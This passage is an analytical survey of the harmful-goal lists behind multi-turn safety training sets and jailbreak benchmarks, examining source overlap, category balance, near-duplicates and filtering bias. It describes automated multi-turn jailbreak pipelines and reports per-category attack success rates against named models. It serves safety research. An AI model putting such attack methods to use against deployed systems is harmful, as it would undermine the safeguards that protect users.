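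MTSA, short for Multi-Turn Safety Alignment, is a training procedure in which the dialogues change as the models improve, so there is no finished set of conversations like SafeMTData. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, gathered goals from five older sets and removed those they considered poor or repeated:

| Source set | Goals before filtering | Goals kept | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
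| AdvBench | 520 | 317 | 15% |
| HarmfulQA | 1,960 | 873 | 42% |
| DangerousQA | 200 | 147 | 7% |
| CatQA | 550 | 339 | 16% |
| HarmBench | 510 | 397 | 19% |
| Total | 3,740 | 2,073 | |

Two of these rows contain errors. Guo and colleagues report removing 171 goals from CatQA, which would leave 379, and 152 from HarmBench, which would leave 358. The errors are in opposite directions and nearly equal, so the total of 2,073 is probably about right, but the split between CatQA and HarmBench is uncertain by about 40 goals. For HarmBench, 358 seems more plausible than 397. Of its 510 goals, 110 come with an image, and the models that Guo and colleagues trained read only text. If they dropped the image goals, 400 remained, and keeping 397 would mean they removed only three others, although they removed at least a quarter of every other set. Elsewhere in the appendix they give the total as 2,400,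 perhaps from before a final round of cleaning.

Two of the five pooled sets, HarmfulQA and CatQA, come from overlapping teams, so the pool doesn't offer five independent views of what counts as harmful. Rishabh Bhardwaj and Soujanya Poria worked on both sets, which together supply 58% of the pool. This is hard to see from the list of sources, where Guo and colleagues credit HarmfulQA to a different pair of researchers, although they name Bhardwaj and Poria when they use the same set for comparison. HarmBench's standard goals also follow the pattern of AdvBench, so those two sources aren't fully separate either.

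Guo and colleagues label AdvBench and HarmBench as human-written and the other three sets as machine-written, which would make about a third of the pool human-written. But AdvBench contains only 50 hand-written goals, so people wrote between 397 and 447 of the 2,073 goals, or about a fifth.

In each of three training rounds, Guo and colleagues draw 600 goals at random, along with 1,000 harmless prompts. An attacker model pursues each goal in a conversation of up to five turns with the model they want to make safer. They then take alternative answers at a given point, continue the conversation to its end from each, and score the outcomes for safety and helpfulness. That model learns to favour the answer that led to the better outcome. The attacker is also trained, so its attack for a given goal is stronger in the third round than it would have been in the first.

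SafeMTData leaves out goals on which the attack fails. From the second round on, MTSA compares several answers that the model itself produced, so it can train on a goal even if none of the answers was fully harmful, as long as one led to a better outcome than another. Harms that the model already handles fairly well can therefore stay in the training.

Most descriptions of MTSA mention the 2,073 goals, but the model doesn't train on all of them. Three draws of 600 give 1,800 goals at most. If each draw was made from the whole pool, some goals came up more than once, and the expected number of distinct goals is

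2,073 × (1 − (1 − 600/2,073)³) ≈ 1,330.

About 740 goals, or 36% of the pool, would then never have been used. Some goals would also, by chance, have been drawn two or three times as often as others. Guo and colleagues trained two models, and if they drew new goals for each, the models didn't train on the same harms.

The attacker's starting data also came from a small set. Guo and colleagues wrote a few examples by hand, used a language model to produce 400 attack dialogues from them, and fine-tuned the attacker on the 100 dialogues that were least alike. They acknowledge that these templates limit the variety of the attacks. The limit applies mainly to tactics, but it can also affect the harms. If the attacker is good at steering conversations towards crimes that a detective or a novelist might ask about, but poor at reaching medical misinformation, it will produce weaker training dialogues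 for medical misinformation even when many of the sampled goals are of that kind.

### Small lists with many dialogues

The training set in *Into the Gray Zone* starts from the 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench and has about nine conversations for each. If the conversations are evenly spread, each goal accounts for 1% of the training examples, compared with about 0.17% in SafeMTData and 0.01% in XGuard-Train. A badly chosen goal therefore affects a share of the examples about a hundred times larger than it would in XGuard-Train.

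But anyone can read a list of 100 goals in a few minutes, and Chao and colleagues recorded which of them came from older lists. Readers can't check the 10,000 goals behind XGuard-Train this way, so they have to trust GPT-4 and whatever filters the dataset's makers applied.

Red Queen (2024) also repeats its goals many times, but more mechanically, through fixed dialogue templates. Red Queen used its data for DPO, and Lu and colleagues used the same format for their own DPO training, but with SafeMTData's goals. Two training sets can therefore have the same format without sharing any goals. Supervised fine-tuning and circuit breakers can also use very different formats for the same goals.

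### How many separate lists are there?

The five training sets in the table use four lists, because X-Boundary's data and SafeMTData share one. MTSA's pool and JailbreakBench both include goals from AdvBench and HarmBench. Grouping lists with a known common source leaves three groups: the circuit-breaker goals, WildJailbreak, and the benchmarks and question sets related to AdvBench and HarmBench.

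This count could go up if Red Queen's goals came from none of these lists. The same is true of STREAM (2025) and MTID (2026), two other training sets for multi-turn safety. The count could also go down, because having no known source in common is a weak form of independence. The circuit-breaker team filtered its goals against HarmBench, which makes copies unlikely, but the two lists could still cover the same harms. Andy Zou co-wrote the papers that introduced AdvBench, HarmBench and circuit breakers, so agreement among those three lists about which harms matter is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never worked together.

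The three groups also differ greatly in size. If a developer combined SafeMTData, XGuard-Train and the *Gray Zone* conversations, 92% of the dialogues would come from goals that GPT-4 wrote for WildJailbreak. The smaller sets would add some new goals and different attack styles, but would hardly change the balance of harms unless the developer gave them extra weight.

People wrote few of the goals. SafeMTData, XGuard-Train, MTSA and the *Gray Zone* set start from 12,773 goals in total, counting repeats. People wrote at most about 550 of these, or 4%, even assuming that they wrote all 100 of JailbreakBench's goals and that every hand-written AdvBench goal survived MTSA's filter. People also chose category names, examples and filters, which determine the general areas that a list covers, but language models generated most of the particular frauds or threats within each area in 2023 or 2024.

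### What the papers leave out

None of the papers reports how many goals its set has in each harm category, except for the *Gray Zone* set, whose goals are evenly divided because JailbreakBench's are. Guo and colleagues write that they combined several sources to cover most harmful categories, but they don't name the categories or show how many goals fall into each. HarmfulQA makes up 42% of their pool, so the range of harms depends heavily on it. To find out how much of MTSA's training concerned fraud, a reader would have to obtain the source sets, repeat the filtering and sort the remaining goals by hand.

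Repeating the filtering would be difficult. Guo and colleagues removed 45% of the goals they collected, including 55% of those from HarmfulQA, to ensure quality and avoid repeats, but they don't report how many they removed for each reason. Little was lost if most were repeats, but if most seemed vague or badly worded, the filtering may have excluded some harms, particularly those that are hard to state in one sentence.

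The papers also describe their goal lists more fully at the start of the pipeline than at the end. Ren and colleagues began with 600 goals and Rahman and colleagues with 10,000, but the papers don't report how many dialogues each goal produced or which goals produced none. Both teams must have had this information when they generated the dialogues, since the attacker and the judge both need the goal. Keeping a goal number and category with each dialogue would take almost no effort and would let other researchers count the surviving goals.

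Ren and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 500 of their dialogues and another on all 1,680, and their attack succeeded about equally often against both, at 34% and 32%. What this result shows about adding goals depends on how many goals the smaller set covered, which could be anywhere from 167 to 500 because each goal has at most three dialogues. If it covered 167, more than tripling the number of goals had almost no effect on this test. If it covered 500, the other 1,180 dialogues added at most 100 goals and were mostly for goals already in the smaller set.

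## How evenly do the goals cover different kinds of harm?

Most papers on multi-turn training sets publish no category counts, so the best figures on coverage come from test sets. Song and colleagues compared MultiBreak, their own benchmark, with four older ones. GPT-5 grouped the category labels of the public data sets into 26 harm categories, and the researchers relabelled every benchmark to match. They then calculated the normalised entropy of each one,

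D = (1 / log K) × Σ −pᵢ log pᵢ,

where K is the number of categories, here 26, and pᵢ is the share of the benchmark's dialogues in category i. D is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if one category has all the dialogues. An empty category adds nothing to the sum. With only four categories, for example, shares of 25% each give 1, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 0.68.

Raising K to the power of D converts a score like 0.76 or 0.81 into a number of categories, which is easier to picture. A benchmark that divided its goals equally among that many categories and had none in the others would have the same score.

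| Benchmark | Dialogues | D | Equally filled categories with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen | 56,000 | 0.680 | 9.2 |
| SafeDialBench | 2,037 | 0.762 | 12.0 |
| MHJ | 537 | 0.810 | 14.0 |
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 0.843 | 15.6 |
| MultiBreak | 10,389 | 0.942 | 21.5 |

Red Queen has about a hundred times as many dialogues as MHJ, which human testers wrote, but it covers the categories less evenly. Its templates turn every goal into the same number of dialogues, so each category's share of the dialogues is the same as its share of the goals.

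Song and colleagues score their own benchmark, MultiBreak, highest, and the comparison favours it in two ways. MultiBreak pools fourteen older data sets, including the other four in the table, and a pooled set's entropy is never lower than the size-weighted average of its parts' entropies. The 26 categories also come from labels used in existing data sets, so a harm missing from all of those sets can't lower any benchmark's score.

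The comparison is more useful for finding gaps. Song and colleagues found that the older benchmarks often had little on unsafe medical guidance, which can lead to misdiagnosis or keep someone from seeing a doctor, or on dangerous technical advice, such as bad instructions for operating machinery. Unlike in most of the other categories, the user may not want to hurt anyone, so someone who compiles a seed list by imagining what a criminal would ask for will probably miss these harms. Some compilers may also have left them out on purpose, because the best answer to a risky medical question is often general information and advice to see a doctor, which doesn't fit a data set built around refusals.

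All five sets in the table are benchmarks, although Red Queen's makers also used their dialogues for training. Nobody seems to have published a comparable table for SafeMTData or XGuard-Train. According to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), the list behind SafeMTData's goals draws on "a wide range of categories", but it could still cover them very unevenly. XGuard-Train presumably began with WildJailbreak's proportions of each kind of harm, but the proportions in its dialogues may be different.

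*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) gives the number of dialogues in each of the 20 categories of its training set, which combines text with images. Harmful health content, for example, has 655 dialogues. A language model could label all 1,680 public SafeMTData dialogues by category in an afternoon, which would allow similar counts for that dataset.

### When only successful attacks stay in the set

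A seed list can be perfectly even and still lead to an uneven set of dialogues. Suppose a team has 100 goals on fraud and 100 on medical advice, makes three attempts at each, and keeps only the dialogues in which the attack succeeds. If 30% of the fraud attempts and 90% of the medical ones succeed, the team ends up with 90 dialogues on fraud and 270 on medical advice. In general, if category i has a share gᵢ of the goals, and each of its goals yields rᵢ usable dialogues on average, its share of the finished set is

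fᵢ = gᵢrᵢ / Σ gⱼrⱼ.

The finished shares match the original ones only if r is the same for every category.

Song and colleagues report the category shares at the start and end of their pipeline, which makes MultiBreak the best documented case of this. MultiBreak is a benchmark, but its filtering resembles that of the training sets. Fine-tuned attacker models wrote dialogues of several lengths for each goal. Four open models then responded to each dialogue, and two judges assessed every response. A dialogue entered the set if at least six of the eight verdicts (75%) counted it as a success and it stayed close enough to its goal. Another model rewrote dialogues with one to five successes for a second test, and those with none were discarded.

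The table below shows the result for MultiBreak's nine broad categories. The first column of figures is for goals and the second is for finished dialogues.

| Category | Share of goals | Share of dialogues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk regulated advice | 8.2% | 24.8% | × 3.0 |
| Cyber intrusion and malware | 10.0% | 16.2% | × 1.6 |
| Harmful speech and information integrity | 17.5% | 15.9% | × 0.9 |
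| Privacy, property and public order | 14.5% | 13.2% | × 0.9 |
| Weapons and hazardous substances | 8.8% | 7.5% | × 0.9 |
| Self-harm and manipulative AI risks | 3.7% | 2.7% | × 0.7 |
| Violence and exploitation | 12.5% | 8.7% | × 0.7 |
| Sexual and adult content | 4.6% | 2.3% | × 0.5 |
| Fraud and market deception | 20.2% | 8.7% | × 0.4 |

Regulated advice (mostly medical, legal and financial) ended up with seven times as many dialogues as fraud, relative to each category's share of the goals. Song and colleagues explain the larger shifts by how hard each category is to jailbreak and how strongly the tested models' safety training suppresses it. This explanation seems right, but their figures contradict their claim that the overall order of the categories stayed the same. Fraud fell from first place to joint fifth, and regulated advice rose from seventh to first.

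They also describe the small categories as holding similar proportions before and after, because the differences are only one or two percentage points. But a category that starts at 4.6% and drops 2.3 points loses half its share.

The pipeline should have limited the drift by removing each goal from the pool once it had led to an accepted dialogue, so that later rounds concentrated on the goals that remained. The finished benchmark contains 2,665 of the 3,010 starting goals. The losses were uneven across the source lists. The benchmark lost 73 of the 301 goals from Do-Not-Answer, a 2023 set of questions that a responsible model should decline, but only one of the 155 from HarmBench.

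Still, lost goals can explain only a small part of the rise in regulated advice. The category had about 247 of the starting goals. Even if all of these survived and every lost goal came from another category, advice would make up only 9.3% of the remaining goals. Song and colleagues also took 2,201 dialogues from older multi-turn sets, but those sets had little advice in them, so most of the increase to 24.8% must come from advice goals that each led to many dialogues. A training pipeline could therefore keep almost every goal and still produce dialogues with a very different mix of harms than its seed list.

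### How much the entropy reveals

For the nine broad categories, K is 9 and log K is 2.197, using natural logarithms. The starting shares give

D = 2.081 / 2.197 ≈ 0.95,

and the finished shares give

D = 2.004 / 2.197 ≈ 0.91.

This is equivalent to a drop from 8.0 to 7.4 equally filled categories out of nine. By these scores, the pipeline made the set only slightly less even, but 23% of the dialogues would have to move to another category to restore the original proportions.

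The score misses most of this because its formula uses only the sizes of the shares and ignores which category each belongs to. Fraud and regulated advice came close to exchanging shares, and an exact exchange would have left D unchanged. D fell slightly, mainly because the largest share is larger than before and the smaller categories shrank further.

In a training set with MultiBreak's final proportions, about one in four refusals would concern medical, legal or financial advice, and fewer than one in eleven would concern fraud. Many of the refusals on advice might be unwanted, since most developers allow legal advice.

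The score also doesn't measure the total number of dialogues. A set with only 26 dialogues, one per category, would have a perfect D of 1. Near-duplicates also count as much as distinct dialogues.

### Uneven success and the choice of target model

Jailbreaks seeking regulated advice may succeed so often partly because judges disagree about what counts as harmful advice. Song and colleagues compared the verdicts of several judges on answers from a small DeepSeek model. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard agreed with a GPT judge 91% of the time on financial theft and economic crimes, but only 22% of the time on unlicensed legal or governance advice. A judge that counts any specific legal answer as a violation will keep far more dialogues than one that counts only answers likely to cause damage, so the choice of judge can determine how large a category becomes.

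The permitted length of the dialogues also affects coverage. Song and colleagues looked at the five categories in which single-message attacks succeeded least often, and found that dialogues of six user messages had success rates up to 44.8 percentage points higher. Picking the five lowest categories exaggerates the gain somewhat, because some of them probably scored low by chance. Even so, a pipeline that stops after two or three messages may well lose more goals from these categories than one that allows six.

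X-Teaming, the attack method behind XGuard-Train, also succeeded more often in some categories than in others. Rahman and colleagues tested it on HarmBench goals in six categories and report the percentage of goals on which it succeeded. The goal counts in the table are the ones that reproduce all of their percentages, including the overall rates.

| Category | Goals | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
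|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 33 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Illegal | 47 | 97.9% | 74.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Chemical/biological | 19 | 100% | 57.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Harassment/bullying | 16 | 87.5% | 56.2% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Misinformation | 27 | 88.9% | 48.1% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| Harmful | 17 | 82.4% | 41.2% | 64.7% | 94.1% |
| Overall | 159 | 94.3% | 67.9% | 87.4% | 98.1% |

The smaller categories have so few goals that one more success adds about six percentage points to the success rate. The attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used up to fifty plans per goal instead of ten. Even so, the gaps between the models are large. Cybercrime attacks succeeded easily against every model, but attacks involving chemical or biological harm always succeeded against three of these models and failed on eight of 19 goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they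 succeeded on all 19.

The mix of categories shifts more when the attacks target a better-defended model. Suppose a team builds a training set from these 159 goals and keeps one dialogue for each goal on which an attack succeeds. With DeepSeek V3 as the target, 156 goals remain, and cybercrime's share rises only from 20.8% to 21.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 108 remain. Cybercrime's share rises to 30.6%, the "harmful" category falls from 10.7% to 6.5%, and the normalised entropy over the six categories drops from 0.96 to 0.89.

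XGuard-Train's mix of harm categories may have stayed fairly close to WildJailbreak's, since its three target models are all in the table and were jailbroken much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the training set had only two to five plans per goal, compared with ten in this test. With fewer attempts, hard goals are more likely to fail, which probably widens the gaps between categories.

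### How labels change the counts

All these scores depend on the categories used to sort the goals. The *Gray Zone* training set is perfectly even over JailbreakBench's ten categories, so it scores 1 with K = 10. If each of those ten matched a different one of Song and colleagues' 26 categories, the same set would score 0.71 with K = 26, just above Red Queen. MultiBreak scores 0.94 over its 26 narrow categories and 0.91 over the nine broad ones.

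What counts as an even spread also depends on the taxonomy. Song and colleagues divide computer crime into three categories (malware, intrusion and phishing) but have only one for self-harm. A set spread evenly over their 26 categories would therefore have three times as many goals about computer crime as about self-harm. A set spread evenly over JailbreakBench's ten headings might have no self-harm goals. Splitting a topic into more categories gives it more weight, often unintentionally.

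Many goals also fit more than one category. The goal about misleading refund terms, for example, could fit Song and colleagues' "Scams and Impersonation", whose definition mentions false advertising, or their "False Advertising and Market Manipulation". Their definitions of malware and intrusion both include unauthorised access to computer systems. A labelling model has to assign each goal to one category, and if it usually picks the same one of two overlapping categories, the other will look neglected.

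Some of the goals that Rahman and colleagues print from XGuard-Train could also fit more than one category. A goal about revealing someone's personal information is labeled "Threats and Intimidation", and one about collecting someone's personal information to harass them is labeled "Cyberbullying". Both could just as well be labeled "Privacy Violations", another category on the list, which would then have three of the 15 sampled goals instead of one.

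One solution is to allow several labels. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), which introduced the STREAM training set, describes how annotators who knew the attacker's aim from the start labelled 2,177 dialogues turn by turn. When a turn showed an intent to attack, they could assign it to one or more of 37 categories, grouped into seven domains, and rate its severity from 0 to 10. This records more than a single label does and can show a conversation moving from one harm to another. But the entropy formula requires shares that add up to 1, so scoring STREAM would first require deciding how to divide a turn that has more than one label.

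Relabelling several sets with one taxonomy, as Song and colleagues did, makes them easier to compare. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) does this for training data, mapping dialogues to one set of risk categories and then sampling evenly across those categories. This removes the differences between the original taxonomies, but any systematic error by the labeller affects every set.

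Rare categories are also a problem because researchers often need a minimum number of examples in each. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used MultiBreak, which Liu and Yang had also worked on, to study whether a few test prompts can predict how easily a model can be jailbroken. They took the last message from 2,666 of its dialogues, almost exactly the number of distinct goals, so they probably used one dialogue per goal. Instead of using MultiBreak's 26 categories, they had GPT-4o sort the material into 19 new ones.

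Seven of the 19 categories were too small for the analysis. The researchers removed espionage (18 attacks) and tax evasion (26). They merged animal abuse and weapons into "violence and harm", political manipulation into misinformation, and cyberbullying and self-harm into hate speech. This left eleven harmful categories, ranging in size from drug manufacturing (88 attacks) to violence (443).

These decisions make sense for a study of prediction, which needs enough prompts per category for stable results, but the new categories are misleading as a description of coverage. A reader who saw only the final counts wouldn't know that the data contained any self-harm goals. The loss doesn't show in the entropy either, which is 0.94 over the eleven harmful categories, the same as MultiBreak's original score over 26.

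Merging categories also affects any later attempt to sample evenly. For one experiment, Helm and colleagues drew 50 attacks from each of the eleven categories. At most 60 of the 317 attacks under hate speech concerned self-harm, so a random draw of 50 would include at most nine or ten of them on average. As a separate category, self-harm would have had 50. A safe reply to someone asking about self-harm has little in common with a refusal to write abuse, so a training set sampled this way could include many "hate speech" examples and still teach a model very little about self-harm.

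GPT-4o also labeled 254 of the attacks, about one in ten, as non-harmful, a category that MultiBreak doesn't have. If it was judging the goals, about a tenth of the benchmark may not describe a harm, despite the filters. If it was judging only the last messages, many of them probably looked harmless because the rest of the conversation was missing.

In this version, 297 attacks, or about 11%, concern unlicensed advice, compared with 24.8% of the dialogues in the full benchmark. The two taxonomies don't match exactly, but the difference is about what one would expect if advice goals had led to more dialogues than the others. A table of categories for a training set should therefore count goals and finished dialogues separately.

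## How many seed goals are repeats, and what do repeats do?

If 30 of the 100 goals in a category are rewordings of the same request, 29 are surplus copies and the category has only 71 distinct goals. Researchers call such rewordings near-duplicates. Neither a category count nor the length of a seed list reveals them. On AdvBench, about 60% of the 520 goals are surplus copies, even by the stricter of two published counts.

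### How a program finds near-duplicates

The simplest way to find repeats is to look for identical text. *REACT* (2026), a paper on controlling how language models reason, describes a check that ignores differences in capital letters, spacing and character encoding, and notes that it can't detect paraphrases.

Exact matching finds very few repeats in lists of harmful goals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Removing prompts that appeared in more than one benchmark cut the total by 1.4%, to 1,946. Most of the 27 removed were probably AdvBench goals that StrongREJECT, another of the five, had copied. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts 25 such copies.

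To find goals that match in meaning, a program usually works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each goal into a vector.
2. For each pair of goals, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and close to 0 for most unrelated texts.
3. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the program treats the two goals as the same.
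4. It keeps one goal from each group of matches and deletes the rest.

A list of n goals has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 134,940 for AdvBench, which a computer can compare in seconds. The difficult part is choosing the threshold. Here are two pairs of harmless questions, with invented similarity scores:

| Pair | Same request? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I fix a dripping tap?" and "Water keeps leaking from my kitchen faucet. What can I do?" | yes | 0.78 |
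| "How do I claim a refund for a cancelled flight?" and "How do I claim a refund for a cancelled concert?" | no | 0.86 |

No single threshold works for both pairs, because the two refund questions share nearly all their words and the two tap questions share almost none. A threshold of 0.9 is too high to catch the repeated tap question, so both versions stay on the list. At 0.7, the program deletes one of the refund questions, although flights and concerts have different refund rules. At 0.82, it makes both mistakes.

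Shared wording raises the similarity score between two embeddings, even though embeddings are meant to capture meaning. This affects harmful goals because so many begin with the same few words, such as a request to write a tutorial. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model trained for clustering and search partly to reduce this effect. They also note that no similarity threshold is generally accepted.

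The grouping method also affects how many goals count as repeats. Suppose goal A resembles B and B resembles C, but the similarity between A and C falls below the threshold. A program that groups all connected goals keeps one of the three, while a program that goes down the list and deletes only direct matches may keep both A and C.

Teams also differ in which goal they keep. Golchin and Wetter pick one from each group at random, while Song and colleagues keep the version with the best attack performance. The second rule could be a poor choice for a training set because a vague goal is often easier to satisfy than a specific one, so the rule may keep the vaguest wording in each group.

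### What the counts show

Song and colleagues published the widest set of counts when they built MultiBreak. They merged the goals from their single-turn sources and removed near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.7.

| Single-turn set | Goals before | Goals left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakDetection | 2,067 | 853 | 41% |
| JBV28K | 2,000 | 1,004 | 50% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | 301 | 32% |
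| AdvBench | 520 | 125 | 24% |
| SORRY-Bench | 450 | 234 | 52% |
| LatentJailbreak | 416 | 14 | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 300 | 243 | 81% |
| HarmBench (standard goals) | 200 | 155 | 78% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| JailbreakBench (new goals only) | 55 | 43 | 78% |
| Total | 7,047 | 3,010 | 43% |

LatentJailbreak has about 30 entries for each goal left after removing repeats, which suggests that it puts a few requests into many templates. The three sets that kept the highest shares of their goals, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, are all fairly small. A small set has fewer chances for a repeat, but size explains only part of the difference, since MaliciousInstruct has only 100 goals and lost 62% of them.

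The last column can understate the share of original goals in a set, because Song and colleagues merged the sets before removing repeats, so a goal that two sets share can count for only one of them. The numbers in the third column add up to 3,010, the size of the merged pool, which confirms that no goal counts twice. MaliciousInstruct's low share could mean that its goals repeat each other, or that they also appear in AdvBench and the program kept AdvBench's versions. The paper doesn't separate these two kinds of repeat.

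Merging also makes accidental matches more likely. In the merged pool, the program compares each AdvBench goal with 7,046 others instead of 519. Even if AdvBench had no repeats, some of its goals would probably score above 0.7 against a goal in the other sets.

Some of the removed goals may not have been repeats. The pool had 3,010 goals after two filters, one for near-duplicates and one in which GPT-4o-mini checked that each goal was harmful. The table's caption mentions only the near-duplicate filter, but the table's total matches the size of the pool after both. The harmfulness check could have removed some Do-Not-Answer questions, since a classifier may not flag every question that a responsible model should decline.

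A second count helps separate these explanations for AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter compared its 520 goals only with each other, using a different embedding model and a threshold of 0.9, and kept 207. The other 313 repeated goals already in AdvBench. Song and colleagues removed 395 goals, and if the two embedding models behave similarly, repeats within AdvBench account for at least 79% of those removals.

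The results for other sets suggest that 0.7 is too low. Chao and colleagues made sure that each goal in JailbreakBench was unique, yet the program dropped 12 of their 55 new goals. Some of the 12 may match goals in other sets, but the program may also have merged goals that human readers considered different. The program also dropped nearly half the goals in SORRY-Bench, although Xie and colleagues had already removed duplicates. SORRY-Bench has ten goals for each of many narrow categories, and different requests about one narrow harm will have similar embeddings.

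The threshold is also hard to interpret because Song and colleagues name a Qwen3 embedding model in their main text but a sentence transformer, an older kind, in the appendix that contains the table. Embedding models spread their scores differently, so 0.7 can be a stricter threshold with one model than with another. Anyone repeating the count would have to guess which model to use.

The best way to settle such doubts is to have people read some of the deleted pairs. Song and colleagues had people check their judges' verdicts, but they don't report a similar check for near-duplicates. One person could read 100 pairs from just above the threshold and 100 from just below in a few hours, which would show which kind of mistake was more common.

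Their counts for multi-turn sets are lower than the sets' sizes suggest as well:

| Multi-turn set | Goals or dialogues before | Distinct goals | Share left | Dialogues per distinct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 537 | 406 | 76% | 1.3 |
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 961 | 69% | 1.5 |
| SafeDialBench | 2,037 | 1,078 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Red Queen | 1,400 | 656 | 47% | 85 |

The first three rows start from a count of dialogues. Two dialogues with the same goal may differ in every message, and a team may have wanted both, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault. Red Queen starts from 1,400 goals, which its makers presumably thought were different. Each goal went into 40 templates, so every repeat added 40 dialogues on something the set already covered.

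Neither Song and colleagues nor Golchin and Wetter counted repeats in the circuit-breaker list or WildJailbreak, from which SafeMTData and XGuard-Train took their goals. Language models wrote both lists, and one wrote most of AdvBench, but the three may not be equally repetitive. If XGuard-Train's 10,000 goals contained as large a share of copies as AdvBench does at the 0.9 threshold, about 4,000 would be distinct. If its share matched HarmBench's, the number would be far closer to 10,000.

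### Earlier complaints about AdvBench

Researchers have known about AdvBench's repeats for years. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used only 50 of AdvBench's goals in one experiment because so many were duplicates, but they didn't say how many.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 goals, or 5%, ask for instructions for making a bomb. This count covers a single topic, so it doesn't conflict with the much higher totals above. They concluded that lists written by language models tend to be repetitive, which fits the goal-writing procedure in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

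The 2024 survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* describes the AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and HarmfulQ datasets as highly similar, but it also gives no count. If that is right, some of Do-Not-Answer's losses in the MultiBreak table probably come from overlap with AdvBench.

Golchin and Wetter later measured how similar the repeats are. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's goals have a near-duplicate on the list, and at 0.99 more than 11% still do. At 0.85, only about 11% have no near-duplicate. Removing the repeats at that threshold would leave more than 11% of the list, because one goal from each group of near-duplicates would stay. For example, if 100 goals formed 50 pairs, every goal would have a near-duplicate, but 50 distinct goals would remain.

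To see whether such figures are unusual, they made the same comparison on a random sample of 520 problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Nearly 94% had no twin at 0.85. Matching AdvBench's size matters because each item in a bigger list has more chances of a match. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to AdvBench, because its goals are single sentences with similar openings, while a mathematics problem usually has several sentences with their own names and objects. But the gap between 11% and 94% is too large for this difference in form to be the main reason.

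Their figures for HarmBench are less clear. They report that 16% of its standard goals have a twin at a threshold of 0.85, against 3.5% of a matching sample from GSM8K, and that the share of unique goals reaches 85% only at 0.9. If 15% of the goals still have a twin at 0.9, removing repeats should leave at most 185 of the 200, but they also write that all 200 remained at that threshold. Either the share of unique goals jumps to 100% between 0.85 and 0.9, or one of the figures is wrong. In any case, HarmBench has far fewer repeats than AdvBench, probably because people wrote its goals and revised them several times.

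### What repeats do to a training set

If a goal appears k times on a seed list and each appearance leads to m dialogues, it accounts for km training examples, or km/N of a set of N examples.

Suppose a team has 200 entries on its seed list and makes three dialogues for each. Twenty are versions of the goal about misleading refund terms, and the other 180 are all different. The refund goal then gets 60 of the 600 dialogues, while every other goal gets three.

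| | List with repeats | Repeats removed | Repeats replaced with new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct goals | 181 | 181 | 200 |
| Dialogues | 600 | 543 | 600 |
| Dialogues on the refund goal | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Refund goal's share | 10% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Replacing the 19 surplus entries costs nothing extra in dialogues, and the team covers 19 more goals.

If the team keeps only successful attacks, and attacks succeed twice as often for the refund goal as for the other goals, the refund goal's share rises further, from 10% to 18%.

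If every AdvBench entry led to the same number of dialogues, the 24 goals on one kind of weapon would make up 4.6% of the examples. Increasing m wouldn't change this share, because it adds the same number of dialogues to every entry. A developer might want to give such a serious topic extra weight, but the share in AdvBench wasn't a deliberate choice.

At least one published training pool, MTSA's, contains some of these repeats. Guo and colleagues kept 317 AdvBench goals in it after removing those they considered poor or repeated. Golchin and Wetter count 207 distinct goals in AdvBench at 0.9, so at least 110 of the 317 must be surplus copies. That is about 5% of the pool, too little to dominate the training but enough to make the pool look larger than it is.

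The attacker model writes a new conversation each time a goal repeats, so the dialogues aren't identical, but they may vary less than the same number of dialogues planned together. When a model writes several plans for one goal at once, it can make them different from each other. If the same goal appears in 20 separate entries, the model starts again each time and may produce its most obvious plan in all 20. Repeats also undermine the rule in MultiBreak's pipeline that removes a goal from the pool after a successful attack. If 19 copies of the goal stay in the pool, the attacker will keep returning to it, so the rule works only if the copies have already been removed.

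Repeats distort tests as well. If safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse every version of that one request for bomb instructions, its attack success rate on AdvBench can fall by up to 4.6 percentage points. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) points out that common safety sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, which already makes it hard to compare models reliably. With 520 independent goals and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. If all versions of a repeated goal always produce the same result, AdvBench effectively has 207 goals, and the margin is about 7 points. Repeats shared between a training set and a test cause a separate problem, because the model has then been trained on the test's goals.

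### More goals, or more dialogues for each goal?

Each training dialogue requires many language model calls for the attacker, the target, the judge and the safe reply. If 60 dialogues cover one kind of refund fraud, the last few probably teach the model very little, and the team could have spent the money on a harm that the set doesn't cover. The extra examples might even do some damage, because a model trained on twenty times as many refusals about refunds as about any other topic could start to refuse ordinary questions about refunds.

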